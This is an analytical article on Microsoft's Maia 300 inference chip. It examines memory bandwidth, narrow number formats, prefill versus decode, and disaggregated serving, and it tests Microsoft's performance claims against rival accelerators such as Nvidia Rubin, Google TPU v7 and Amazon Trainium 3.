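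In standard MXFP4, 32 four-bit numbers share an 8-bit scale, so each block takes 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per number. The table applies this to 70 billion weights. The exact width of the new formats is unclear, so the last row assumes 2.5 bits per number, including any scales.

| Storage format | Size of the weights | Bytes saved compared with 8 bits | Time to read at 18 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 70 GB | – | 3.9 ms |
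| MXFP4 (4.25 bits) | 37 GB | 47% | 2.1 ms |
| 2.5 bits (assumed) | 22 GB | 69% | 1.2 ms |

With MXFP4, the chip receives as many weights per second as it would with 8-bit weights at 34 TB/s. With 2.5-bit weights, the equivalent bandwidth is 58 TB/s. Maia 200 can also use MXFP4, so a comparison of the two chips should not count that saving toward Maia 300's gain. Only the enhancements and the formats below 3 bits are new in Maia 300.

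Narrow formats also save capacity. Storing the KV cache in MXFP4 instead of 8 bits would shrink the cache for a 100,000-token conversation from 16.4 GB to 8.7 GB, so Maia 300 could hold 28 of these caches instead of 15 alongside the model. Borkar and Dighe write in Microsoft's launch post that narrower formats allow larger models, longer contexts and more simultaneous sessions for the same power.

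Reading fewer bytes also brings a model closer to the compute limit. With 2.5-bit weights and FP4 arithmetic, a dense model with short conversations would become compute-bound on Maia 300 at about 120 conversations, compared with 192 for 4-bit weights.

The conversion has to keep up with the memory, which delivers about 34 trillion MXFP4 numbers per second at 18 TB/s. If each number took one operation, the vector processors of a Maia 200 with 36 tiles could convert about 18 trillion per second, and they would have no time for anything else. Separate conversion circuits avoid that bottleneck.

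Maia 300's vector engines also have new instructions for softmax and casting, according to Peddie. Softmax turns attention scores into proportions that add up to 1, and it requires an exponential for every score. Casting converts numbers from one format to another, for example when a vector engine has computed results in 16 bits and the next step expects 8. Both jobs could otherwise hold up the rest of the chip, since a Maia 200 tile's tensor unit does about 85 times as many operations per second in FP4 as its vector processor does in 16 bits.

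### What narrow formats cost in accuracy

A 4-bit number in MXFP4 can have only eight sizes, from 0 to 6, each positive or negative. The scale shared by a block of numbers has to be a power of two. If the largest weight in a block is 0.9, the standard method picks a scale of 0.125, so the largest size it can represent is 0.75. A weight of 0.02 in the same block becomes zero. Nvidia's NVFP4 reduces such errors with smaller blocks of 16 numbers and scales that can fall between powers of two, but it uses 4.5 bits per number.

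*M2XFP* (2026), which proposes a rival 4-bit format, compares accuracy when both weights and activations have 4 bits. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.38% in MXFP4 and 2.52% in NVFP4 for models with 7 or 8 billion weights. It fell by 12.12% in MXFP4 for a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. That loss is a concern for Maia 300, which is intended partly for reasoning, but the model is far smaller than those a large service typically runs, and small models usually lose more accuracy from rounding.

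Better conversion can recover much of the lost accuracy. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) presents two add-on techniques that cut MXFP4's accuracy loss by 62% on average and reduce its gap to NVFP4 from 10% to less than 1%. The original gap is much larger than the roughly 3% in *M2XFP*, so MXFP4's accuracy loss clearly depends on the models, the tests and the conversion method. Microsoft's enhanced version may address the same weakness, but the press reports do not explain the enhancement.

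These losses may also overstate the accuracy lost when a narrow format is used only for storage. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) treats narrowing the weights alone, the weights and activations together, and the KV cache as separate cases. Rounding only the weights usually reduces accuracy less than rounding the activations too, because activations include more extreme values. Maia 200 can multiply FP4 weights by FP8 activations, which keeps most of the bandwidth saving. This may give up some of the chip's peak FP4 compute, but the loss matters little while memory is the limit.

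There is less evidence on storing weights in fewer than 3 bits. A 2-bit number can have only four values, so engineers often have to train the model with the rounding in place to let the weights adapt. Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, call this an effective way to save memory at an acceptable loss. But they write that the effect on practical tasks is poorly understood, because many comparisons measure only how well a model predicts text. *MXCode* (2026) covers another approach, vector quantization, in which one short code stands for a group of numbers.

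Microsoft can train its own models for very narrow formats. For models from other developers, it would need their cooperation or a conversion method that works after training. The launch coverage includes no accuracy results for the new formats, so the equivalent of 58 TB/s is only a possibility for now.

### Who has to write the software

Explicit placement makes more work for programmers and ties their code to one chip. They have to plan transfers, assign semaphores and decide what stays in SRAM, and on Maia 300 also choose among HBM stacks. Hoefler concedes that caches are simplest for beginners and let programmers get a program working sooner. Code tuned for Maia 200 may run on Maia 300, but programmers will probably have to change at least where it puts data.

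Microsoft replies that most developers will never see these details. They can start from PyTorch, a widely used framework for AI models, and call ready-made routines for common operations. For new operations they can use Triton, a language in which the programmer describes the calculation on blocks of data and a compiler works out the details. Dighe and Levin also list a simulator, a profiler and a debugger. But for near-peak performance, they point developers to Microsoft's own Nested Parallel Language, which gives explicit control over data movement and SRAM. Hoefler likewise promises only reasonable performance from the compilers and leaves the most demanding routines to experts.

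People who program Nvidia's chips face some of the same work. Hoefler points out that researchers have published four versions of the FlashAttention program, each adapted to new GPU hardware. Recent Nvidia chips also have engines for moving data, which programmers have to direct explicitly. But many companies and universities write code for Nvidia's chips, while Microsoft itself has to pay for most of the work on Maia.

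Microsoft's scale makes that effort easier to justify. A gigawatt powers about 575,000 accelerators, so a routine that makes all of them 10% faster is worth as much as 57,500 more accelerators. A company with a few hundred chips could not justify the same effort.

Customers who use a model through Microsoft's services do not write Maia code, so they are not tied to the chip the way Microsoft's engineers are. Standard number formats also make it easier to move models between chips. NAND Research notes that Microsoft replaced its own MX6 and MX9 formats with industry-standard ones in Maia 200. Maia 300's formats below 3 bits may partly reverse that change, because the industry's 2023 standard for block formats includes none below 4 bits. A model trained for one of these sub-3-bit formats could still run on other chips after conversion to a wider format, but it would need more memory and bandwidth.

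## Handling prompt processing, where compute is the limit

Faster memory barely speeds up prefill for long prompts, because compute limits it. The first word of the answer can't appear until prefill finishes, so a user with a long document waits longer than they would if Maia 300 had a larger gain in compute.

### A prompt of 100,000 tokens

The made-up model with 70 billion FP4 weights needs 140 billion operations on its weights for each token, or 14 quadrillion for a prompt of 100,000 tokens. That takes 1.0 second at Maia 300's FP4 peak of 13.8 petaflop/s.

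Attention takes even longer. The model relates every token to all the earlier ones, so this work grows with the square of the prompt's length. If eight comparisons share each stored key, each pair of tokens takes about 2.6 million operations across the 80 layers, and the prompt's 5 billion pairs add another 13 quadrillion operations. The keys and values are stored in 8 bits, so the chip does this work at its FP8 peak of 6.9 petaflop/s and finishes in 1.9 seconds.

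The whole prompt therefore needs at least 2.9 seconds of arithmetic. Reading the weights once and writing the finished KV cache moves 51 GB, which takes 2.9 milliseconds, a thousandth as long. Intermediate results that don't fit in SRAM add to this traffic, but even ten times as much traffic would take only 1% as long as the arithmetic. The table compares the two real chips with two hypothetical ones.

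| Chip | Peak compute, FP4 | Memory bandwidth | Shortest prefill time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 200 | 10.1 petaflop/s | 7 TB/s | 4.0 s |
| Maia 200 with Maia 300's bandwidth | 10.1 petaflop/s | 18 TB/s | 4.0 s |
| Maia 300 | 13.8 petaflop/s | 18 TB/s | 2.9 s |
| Maia 300 if compute had kept pace with bandwidth | 26 petaflop/s | 18 TB/s | 1.5 s |

Hoefler gives 0.3 to 4 seconds as the typical limit on the wait for the first token. A single Maia 300 would meet even the 4-second limit only if its software reached 73% of peak compute. Operators can shorten the wait by spreading the prompt over several accelerators, but the total arithmetic stays the same.

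Bandwidth does help with some short prompts. On Maia 300, prefill becomes compute-bound at the same token counts as a decode batch, about 192 for a dense FP4 model and about 3,070 for a mixture of experts with Qwen3's proportions. A prompt of a few hundred tokens to the mixture of experts is therefore memory-bound even in prefill, unless the software processes several prompts together.

### How much of the work is prefill

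Prefill's share of the work depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer, and on how much of the prompt the system has already processed. The next table shows how much of one Maia 300's time each request takes for prefill and decode at peak rates. The decode times are for a chip handling as many conversations as fit in its memory, which keeps each step within 20 milliseconds. The last column divides a rack of 96 accelerators between prefill and decode in proportion to these times.

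| Request | Prompt and answer (tokens) | Prefill | Decode | Accelerators for prefill and decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a long document | 100,000 and 1,000 | 2.9 s | 1.0 s | 71 and 25 |
| Problem that needs long reasoning | 10,000 and 10,000 | 0.12 s | 1.6 s | 7 and 89 |
| One step of an agent, with the first 98,000 tokens already in the KV cache | 100,000 and 1,000 | 0.10 s | 1.0 s | 8 and 88 |

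When answering questions about long documents, one of Microsoft's intended uses, Maia 300 would spend nearly three-quarters of its time on prompt processing, which its extra bandwidth does not speed up. A version with 26 petaflop/s would handle about 1.5 times as many of these requests. By the earlier upper estimate, the additional compute would need 460 W per accelerator and raise the rack's power by about a quarter. For this service, it would have been worth the electricity unless answers were longer than about 3,500 tokens. This comparison leaves out the cost of the extra silicon, which would favour Microsoft's choice.

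Real services can depend even more on prefill. Pratyush Patel, Esha Choukse and colleagues at the University of Washington and Microsoft published request data from two Azure services in their 2024 paper on the Splitwise system. In the coding service, the median prompt was 1,500 tokens and the median answer was 13. In the conversation service, the medians were 1,020 and 129. The data date from 2023, before long reasoning and coding agents became common, so today's proportions are probably different.

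Agents can raise or lower prefill's share of the work. Suppose an agent calls the model 50 times and each call adds 2,000 tokens, such as a file or the output of a program, until the context reaches 100,000. Prefill takes 58 seconds in total if the chip processes the whole context again at every call, but only 2.9 seconds if it keeps the KV cache and processes just the new tokens.

The cache has to be stored between calls, but it would take up 16 GB of HBM, which is too valuable to leave idle for long. It could be kept in the host processor's memory instead. A 16-lane PCIe 6.0 connection carries about 128 GB/s in each direction, so bringing the cache back would take about 0.13 seconds, far less than computing it again. The cache can be reused only while the beginning of the text stays exactly the same. If an agent shortens or edits an early part of its context, the chip has to recompute everything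 after the change.

### Separate groups of accelerators

Microsoft's answer to the shortage of compute in prefill is to run prefill and decode on separate groups of accelerators. Peddie reports that it sizes prefill workers and decode workers independently, and gives long-document services more of the first and chat services more of the second. A worker here is one or more accelerators that together hold a working copy of the model. A request passes through these steps:

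1. A scheduler sends the prompt to a prefill worker, which computes the keys and values for every layer and the first token of the answer.
2. The prefill worker sends the KV cache over the network to the memory of a decode worker. It can send each layer's part as soon as it is ready.
3. The decode worker adds the conversation to its batch and produces the remaining tokens, while the prefill worker starts on another prompt.

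The main benefit of running prompt processing and token generation on separate accelerators is that answers arrive more steadily. If one accelerator did both in turn, a new 100,000-token prompt would pause every conversation on it for 2.9 seconds, although users expect a token every 20 to 30 milliseconds.

Moving the cache takes little time on a fast network. Microsoft quotes up to 750 GB/s per accelerator for traffic between racks. At that speed, the 16.4 GB cache takes 22 milliseconds to transfer, less than 1% of the prefill time, or twice as long if the figure counts both directions together. If the worker sends each layer as it finishes, only the last layer's 0.2 GB remains to be sent at the end, which takes 0.3 milliseconds. A decode accelerator with 15 such conversations, each lasting 1,000 tokens, receives about one new cache per second, which uses 2% of the link.

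On a slow link, transferring the cache can take as long as the prefill. For short prompts on this model, the two times are equal at about 16 GB/s, roughly a third of what one of Maia 300's 32 Ethernet ports can carry. Longer prompts can use slower links because attention makes prefill time grow faster than cache size.

Two systems from 2024 give an idea of the gains. In simulated clusters based on measurements of Nvidia GPUs, Splitwise achieved up to 1.4 times the throughput of conventional designs at 20% lower cost, or 2.35 times the throughput for the same cost and power. Some of its designs used older or power-limited GPUs for decode. Yinmin Zhong and colleagues reported that their system, DistServe, handled up to 7.4 times as many requests as existing programs while meeting time limits for both the first token and later ones on over 90% of requests. That figure is so high partly because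 it counts only what a system can serve within those limits. Conventional serving programs have also improved since then.

### When separation does not pay

Running prefill and decode on separate groups of chips adds no compute. If the chips are identical, the expensive HBM4 is mostly idle in the prefill group, as are the arithmetic units in the decode group. Running both phases on the same chip could use this idle hardware.

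In the long-document example, a decode step for 15 conversations spends 15.6 milliseconds reading memory and needs about 0.7 milliseconds of arithmetic. If reading and arithmetic overlapped perfectly, software could process about 500 tokens of a new prompt in the same step without slowing it. At peak rates, this method, called chunked prefill, would let the long-document service run on a quarter less hardware than two separate groups would need.

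Perfect overlap is hard to achieve, and a chunk that takes slightly too long delays every user in the batch. But Zhu and colleagues achieved a 1.91-fold gain by overlapping different kinds of work, which suggests that good software can capture some of the benefit. A fair test of Microsoft's approach would compare it with chunked prefill rather than with a system that stops decode for each new prompt.

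Separation also suits some requests poorly. A prompt of 1,000 tokens needs only about 10 milliseconds of prefill, so separation would avoid only a short interruption. In the agent example, the decode worker may already hold the cache for the first 98,000 tokens. A separate prefill worker would need a copy of that cache to process the 2,000 new tokens, so it is simpler to take the 0.1 seconds to process them on the decode worker. And a small service may not have enough traffic to keep two groups busy, each with its own copy of the weights.

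### From tray to superpod

Separate groups need a network that lets any accelerator reach any other quickly. In the system Peddie describes, four accelerators share a tray with a host processor, memory and storage, and direct links join the accelerators in pairs. A rack holds 24 trays, or 96 accelerators, which communicate through six switch chips over electrical cables. A second tier of optical switches joins up to 128 racks into what Microsoft calls a superpod, with 12,288 accelerators.

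AI systems usually have one network for nearby chips (scale-up) and another for distant ones (scale-out). Messages between the two networks often have to pass through a host processor or a separate network card. Maia 300 uses one Ethernet-based network for both, and InfoQ notes that KV caches move between prefill and decode workers without leaving it. According to Deutscher, the network can also shift bandwidth between traffic inside the rack and traffic to other racks.

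Maia 200 used Ethernet throughout, with direct links among all four accelerators in a group. According to StorageReview, these links kept the heaviest local traffic off the switches. Microsoft's launch post for Maia 200 gives a maximum of 6,144 accelerators, each with 2.8 TB/s of network bandwidth, counting both directions. Maia 300 doubles that maximum but raises bandwidth per accelerator by only 14%, to 3.2 TB/s counted the same way. Since memory became 2.57 times as fast, waiting for the network is likely to take up a larger share of each decode step than on Maia 200.

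How much a model uses the network depends on how engineers divide it among accelerators. Microsoft uses three methods:

- **Tensor parallelism** splits each weight matrix over several accelerators. Each multiplies its own part, and they then combine their results, typically twice per layer.
- **Expert parallelism** spreads the experts of a mixture of experts over many accelerators, so each token's activations have to cross the network and back.
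- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each group of accelerators a run of consecutive layers. A group passes its activations on only once, after its last layer.

Tensor parallelism stays inside a rack, according to Peddie, while the other two can span racks. The 100,000-token prompt shows why. With tensor parallelism across four accelerators and 8,192 one-byte activations per token, each accelerator must send about 197 GB during prefill. That takes at least 0.12 seconds at the 1.6 TB/s its ports can send, and 0.26 seconds at 750 GB/s, compared with 0.73 seconds for the arithmetic. A pipeline would send 0.8 GB from one group to the next, which takes about a millisecond even between racks.

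In decode, where delay matters more than network bandwidth, the accelerators combine results 160 times for every token, so each extra microsecond of delay adds 0.16 milliseconds to the step. Expert parallelism can move more data than tensor parallelism when it sends a token to eight accelerators and back. It spans racks because large models have too many experts to fit on a few chips. Software can hide part of the transfer time by computing on one set of tokens while another is in transit.

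The shared network also makes it easier to resize the groups. Peddie writes that schedulers can use spare accelerators in another rack without changes to the programs that run on the chips. An operator could therefore move accelerators from decode to prefill when users upload many documents, as long as those accelerators have time to load the model's weights.

### Different chips for the two phases

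Other companies have designed or combined different chips for prefill and decode. Amazon and Cerebras have teamed up to split requests this way, according to Techzine's *Microsoft's Azure Maia chief on the complex future of AI compute*. Amazon's Trainium 3 computes the KV cache from the prompt, and Cerebras's wafer-sized processor, which keeps its data in SRAM, handles decode.

In September 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a processor for prefilling very long contexts, and planned to sell it from the end of 2026. It has up to 30 petaflop/s in Nvidia's FP4 format and 128 GB of GDDR7, a much cheaper memory than HBM. In March 2026 Nvidia presented racks of Groq 3 processors, which rely on SRAM, to speed up decode alongside its GPUs.

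Huawei announced two versions of its Ascend 950 in the same month as Rubin CPX. Both use the same processor die, but the prefill version has 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth and the decode and training version has 4 TB/s. Microsoft could do something similar with Maia 300's chiplets, such as fitting fewer or slower memory stacks for prefill, but the launch coverage mentions no such version.

Specialised chips save money by leaving out hardware that one phase does not use, but the operator has to choose the ratio of prefill to decode chips when buying them. In the earlier table, the same 100,000-token context needs 71 of 96 accelerators for prefill when it is new and only 8 when most of it is in the cache. If a company bought prefill chips for the first case and a software update then improved caching, most of those chips would sit idle, whereas identical accelerators could be switched to decode.

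Microsoft could also leave some prefill to the GPUs it already owns. Techzine reports that Azure picks suitable hardware for each workload, so customers do not have to choose a chip, and that some tasks may continue to run on GPUs. Sending each request entirely to one kind of chip is fairly simple, but splitting a request between a GPU and a Maia 300 would be harder, because the cache would have to cross from the GPU's network to Maia's and both chips would need to store keys and values in compatible formats.

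## Checking Microsoft's performance claims against the numbers and rival chips

Microsoft makes three main claims about Maia 300's speed and efficiency, which the press presents as projections. The file name of the picture at the top of Borkar and Dighe's launch post labels the chip a prototype, so Microsoft may have based the projections partly on early silicon.

| Claim | Compared with | Details needed to check it |
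|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 times the tokens per rack | A Maia 200 rack with half as many accelerators | Model, context length, response speed, number formats on each chip |
| More than 2.5 times the performance per watt | Maia 200 | The same, and whether the watts cover the chip or the rack |
| 40% more tokens per megawatt | "Leading GPU-based systems" | The same, and which GPU |

The launch coverage supplies none of the details in the last column.

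### Seven times the tokens from twice the chips

Peddie divides the sevenfold gain by two, because the new rack holds twice as many accelerators, and gets about 3.5 times the tokens per accelerator. Memory bandwidth rose 2.57-fold, which doesn't explain the remaining factor of about 1.36.

Peak compute also rose by a factor of 1.36, but multiplying this by the 2.57-fold improvement does not explain the claim, even though the product is 3.5. Either reading data or arithmetic limits the speed of a given batch, so better hardware alone speeds it up by 2.57 times at most. To gain more, Maia 300 has to run a larger batch, read fewer bytes or spend less time waiting.

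A limit on response time is enough to produce a larger batch. The next table uses the same made-up model, with 70 billion FP4 weights and conversations of 100,000 tokens. Assuming peak bandwidth on both chips, each batch holds as many conversations as memory and the time limit allow.

| Longest time allowed per token | Maia 200: conversations | Maia 200: tokens per second | Maia 300: conversations | Maia 300: tokens per second | Gain per accelerator |
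|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 11 | 358 | 15 | 962 | 2.7 |
| 20 ms | 6 | 315 | 15 | 962 | 3.1 |
| 15 ms | 4 | 279 | 14 | 953 | 3.4 |
| 10 ms | 2 | 207 | 8 | 867 | 4.2 |
| 8 ms | 1 | 136 | 6 | 810 | 5.9 |

The gain grows as the limit tightens because the 5 milliseconds Maia 200 needs to read the weights take up more of each step. Below about 7.3 milliseconds, a single Maia 200 cannot serve even one such conversation, so the gain becomes infinite. Microsoft could therefore reach 3.5 times with bandwidth and capacity alone by choosing a limit just under 15 milliseconds, and almost any higher figure by choosing a tighter one.

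Different number formats could also explain the gain. Reading 26% fewer bytes per token on the new chip would account for the missing factor of 1.36. If Microsoft stored the KV cache in MXFP4 on Maia 300 and in 8 bits on Maia 200, the new chip's best rate in the example would rise from 962 to about 1,800 tokens per second. That comparison would be unfair because Maia 200 can also use MXFP4.

Faster exchange of data between chips is a third possible explanation. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index from the research group Epoch AI that rates chips for inference by their memory and chip-to-chip links as well as their compute. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) summarises some of the results. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra processor has about 1.9 times the modelled capacity per chip when fast links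 join 72 of them instead of eight, although the silicon is the same. Epoch AI also estimates that a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 on work done by agents, with only 2.5 times the 8-bit compute. These are model estimates, but they suggest that a gain larger than the rise in either bandwidth or compute is not unusual.

Storage can affect performance as much as the chip does. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which WEKA and Nebius ran 512 agent sessions on eight Nvidia GPUs for eight hours. Without extra storage, 60% of the prefill work was reprocessing text the system had already handled. When the companies added shared flash storage for old KV caches, the same GPUs produced 3.7 times as many tokens per hour. Each Maia 300 tray has its own memory and storage, so a test with many repeated prompts could make gains from the tray look like gains from the chip.

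A factor of seven is therefore believable for some workload. But "up to" means this is the best case, and a buyer or rival cannot tell how large the factor would be for a different model or for a user who accepts slower responses.

### Performance per watt and the power of a Maia 200 rack

The second claim follows almost entirely from the first. If a Maia 300 rack produces seven times the tokens of a Maia 200 rack and 2.5 times the tokens per watt, it draws 7 ÷ 2.5 = 2.8 times the power. A Maia 300 rack draws up to 167 kW, so a Maia 200 rack would draw about 60 kW, or 1.24 kW for each of its 48 accelerators. The Maia 300 rack draws 1.74 kW per accelerator.

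Sixty kilowatts is plausible for the Maia 200 rack. Hoefler gives 750 W for the chip, so 48 chips draw 36 kW. That leaves 24 kW for host processors, switches and cooling, or about 0.5 kW per accelerator, compared with 0.8 kW for Maia 300. If this other equipment took the same share of rack power as it does with Maia 300, the Maia 200 rack would draw about 66 kW and the improvement would be nearly 2.8 times, which still fits "more than 2.5".

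The efficiency claim also works for the chips alone. Dividing the 3.5-fold gain by the proportional increase in thermal design power from 750 W to 950 W gives a 2.76-fold gain per watt, or 2.6-fold with the rounded 1 kW in Schilling's headline. The two claims are consistent under either reading, but their consistency is weak evidence for them because any error in the sevenfold figure carries over into the efficiency figure. If Microsoft took the two numbers from different workloads, we can't use the division to infer anything about the old rack.

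### Which GPU Microsoft means

Microsoft claims 40% more tokens per megawatt but does not name the GPU it used for comparison. Deutscher thinks "leading GPU-based systems" probably refers to Nvidia's products. If so, the GPU could still come from at least two generations, because Nvidia's Rubin processors began to replace Blackwell in 2026.

An earlier claim about Maia 200 suggests that the GPU baseline has changed. According to Chiappetta, Microsoft says Maia 200 produces 1.7 times as many tokens per watt as leading GPUs when it runs AI features in Teams, Copilot and Cowork. If Maia 300 is 2.5 times as efficient as Maia 200, it should be about 4.25 times as efficient as those GPUs, far above the 1.4 times in the new claim. Either the workloads differ, or the GPUs in the new comparison are about three times as efficient as those in the old one. A move from Blackwell to Rubin could explain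 that difference, and would make the 40% advantage more impressive than it looks next to the earlier figure of 1.7.

Rubin's efficiency gain over Blackwell Ultra depends heavily on the test. In a September 2026 benchmark round, a system with 72 Rubin processors was 95% faster than Nvidia's GB300, the main Blackwell Ultra system, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Two months later, NVIDIA (2026) reported that Rubin delivered more than ten times Blackwell Ultra's throughput per kilowatt when running Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, at a minimum of 50 tokens per second for each user.

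| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in the test | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power | 101 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

At the limit of 50 tokens per second, the GB300 system served only one request per GPU, where it is least efficient, while Rubin served 32. A more lenient limit would probably let the GB300 run larger batches and narrow the gap. The power figures also need care, because the GB300's works out at 1.25 kW per GPU, less than the 1.4 kW that Nvidia specifies for the processor alone. The Rubin result was still provisional when Nvidia published it.

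OpenAI was more specific about its own inference chip. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* that OpenAI named the GPU it had beaten. OpenAI ran those tests itself, and Nvidia had already superseded the GB300, but readers could at least judge the choice of GPU, which they can't do with Microsoft's comparison.

### Response speed and tokens per megawatt

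A chip's tokens per watt can vary even when the model and the chip's power stay the same, which is one good reason to share the doubts InfoQ reported among practitioners.

One megawatt supplies about 575 Maia 300 accelerators. With 15 of the 100,000-token conversations on each, the example model produces about 553,000 tokens per second per megawatt, and each user receives 64 tokens per second. If the operator instead promises each user 350 tokens per second, each accelerator can serve only one conversation, and the total falls to about 201,000 tokens per second. HBM runs at full bandwidth in both cases, so the power probably changes little. Users get answers more than five times as fast, but each token takes about 2.7 times the electricity.

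The range is much wider in practice. Nexithon Technologies quotes two results for Vera Rubin systems. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, but each user received only 31.9, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests, each user received 160.9 tokens per second, about five times as many, and nine out of ten first tokens appeared within 0.2 seconds, but total output fell by about 98%, to 804 tokens per second.

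The 40% figure cannot be checked without a response speed, because two honest engineers could get opposite results by choosing different speeds. Microsoft could compare Maia 300 with a GPU at a speed where only its own chip is efficient, just as the GB300 was inefficient under the 50-token limit, but there is no sign that it did so.

Goodput, the number of requests per second that finish within every promised time limit, is a better measure. Slow answers count as failures, so an operator can't raise goodput by overloading the system. Goodput per megawatt would still depend on the limits, but anyone who published it would have to state them.

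### Rubin, TPU v7 and Trainium 3

Maia 300 has high memory bandwidth, but Nvidia's and AMD's HBM4 chips have more. It has the same 288 GB of memory as Nvidia's Rubin, but Deutscher puts its bandwidth about 20% lower. The gap is 18% if we use Nvidia's figure of 22 TB/s for Rubin. AMD's HBM4 accelerators are also slightly ahead, at 19.6 TB/s.

The table adds Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium 3, which use the older HBM3E memory. Their figures come from Microsoft's Maia 200 comparison, which heise reprinted, and agree with Google's and Amazon's own. Nvidia lists two FP4 peaks for Rubin, 35 petaflop/s for training and 50 for inference. The table uses the lower figure because the higher one relies on circuits that compress data during the calculation.

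| | Maia 300 | Nvidia Rubin | Google TPU v7 | Amazon Trainium 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | 288 GB | 192 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 18 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 7.4 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s |
| Time to read all of HBM once | 16 ms | 13 ms | 26 ms | 29 ms |
| Peak compute, FP8 | 6.9 petaflop/s | 17.5 petaflop/s | 4.6 petaflop/s | 2.5 petaflop/s |
| Peak compute, FP4 | 13.8 petaflop/s | 35 petaflop/s | – | 2.5 petaflop/s |
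| Machine balance, FP8 (operations per byte) | 383 | 795 | 624 | 514 |
| Machine balance, FP4 (operations per byte) | 767 | 1,591 | – | 514 |

Maia 300 has an unusually low ratio of compute to bandwidth. It has 82% of Rubin's bandwidth but only 39% of its compute, in both FP8 and FP4. With Nvidia's higher FP4 figure, Rubin's ratio would be 2,273 operations per byte, about three times Maia 300's. In FP8, the only narrow format with a known speed for all four chips, Maia 300 has the lowest ratio in the table.

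In FP4, however, Trainium 3 has less compute relative to its bandwidth than Maia 300. It gains no speed from the narrower format, so its balance stays at 514 operations per byte, compared with Maia 300's 767. A designer who wanted mostly bandwidth for 4-bit models could argue that Microsoft still devoted too much silicon to arithmetic. But Trainium 3's FP4 balance is lower because Amazon left out the faster FP4 circuits. Maia 300 has 3.7 times Trainium 3's bandwidth and more compute in every format with a published figure.

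TPU v7 and Trainium 3 reached the market before Maia 300, and Google's next inference chip, TPU v8i, will be a closer match for it. Comparing single accelerators also favours large packages. An operator can buy four Trainium 3 chips instead of one Maia 300 and get slightly more bandwidth and twice the memory, so cost and power per terabyte per second of bandwidth matter more than bandwidth per chip.

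### Testing the 40% against Rubin

The published figures allow a rough estimate of whether Maia 300 could beat Rubin by 40%. Nvidia's benchmark entry lists 101 kW for 32 Rubin GPUs, or about 3.2 kW each, compared with 1.74 kW for each accelerator in a full Maia 300 rack. On those figures, Maia 300 has 48% more memory bandwidth per megawatt than Rubin, but Rubin has 40% more FP4 compute per megawatt, or twice as much with Nvidia's higher figure.

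Which chip performs better then depends on how much of each request is prefill. The next table applies peak rates to the three requests from the discussion of prompt processing, with the same model and number of conversations on each chip.

| Request | Energy on Maia 300 | Energy on Rubin | Maia 300's output per megawatt compared with Rubin's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a 100,000-token document, 1,000-token answer | 6.9 kJ | 6.3 kJ | 8% lower |
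| 10,000-token problem with 10,000 tokens of reasoning | 3.0 kJ | 4.3 kJ | 43% higher |
| One step of an agent, with most of its context already in the cache | 2.0 kJ | 2.8 kJ | 42% higher |

For reasoning and agents, the result is very close to Microsoft's 40%. This may be a coincidence, but it shows that the claim is plausible even against Nvidia's newest generation. For questions about long documents, which Microsoft also names as a use for the chip, Maia 300 would be slightly less efficient than Rubin.

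The estimate depends heavily on Rubin's power draw. If each GPU and its share of the rack drew 2.6 kW instead of 3.2 kW, Maia 300's lead on reasoning and agents would shrink to under 20%. Operators can cap a GPU's power when it mostly does decode. The estimate also assumes that both chips use the same share of their peak rates. Many companies have spent years tuning Nvidia's software, so that assumption probably favours Maia 300.

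### Public benchmarks that could settle the claims

Three public benchmarks could replace these estimates with measurements. No Maia result has come to light in any of them.

MLPerf Inference is the oldest. MLCommons, an industry consortium, sets the models and rules, and companies submit results for their own systems. According to HardverFokusz.hu, the September 2026 round included hardware from AMD, Nvidia and Intel, and a cluster of 512 AMD processors led the test with DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. A Maia entry would allow a direct comparison of throughput, but it would not settle a claim about megawatts unless Microsoft also submitted power figures.

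MLPerf Endpoints, which MLCommons introduced in November 2026, is better suited to checking the 40% claim. It records output at many levels of load, so readers can compare two systems at the response speed they care about. The entries that NVIDIA cites also include power. The benchmark's requests come from coding agents and business workflows whose contexts grow over many steps, the kind of long conversation for which Microsoft designed Maia 300. In the longer sessions, the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th.

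The third benchmark is InferenceX, formerly InferenceMAX, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which runs the tests itself and publishes the settings and logs, so a chip's maker has less control over the result. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) added a test based on recorded coding sessions with contexts of up to a million tokens, in which the KV cache already holds more than 95% of the input. This involves little prefill and many memory reads, which should suit Maia 300. Quilici and colleagues' list of tested or planned hardware includes Nvidia's and AMD's chips and Google's TPUs but not Maia, although they thank Microsoft for supporting the project.

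Other cloud companies' in-house chips have already appeared there. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) gave the first outside inference results for TPU v7 in September and reported up to 50% better performance per dollar. Trainium 3 was added by late November. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) found that both chips matched or beat Nvidia's GB300 on the cost of generating tokens in some tests. Trainium 3 has much less bandwidth and compute than a GB300, so specifications alone would have been a poor guide to that result.

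Microsoft could take part now with Maia 200, which has been in production since the start of 2026. A public result for that chip would test the claim of 1.7 times the tokens per watt of leading GPUs. It would also set the baseline for the sevenfold and 2.5-fold claims, so a single Maia 300 result in 2027 could confirm or refute both.
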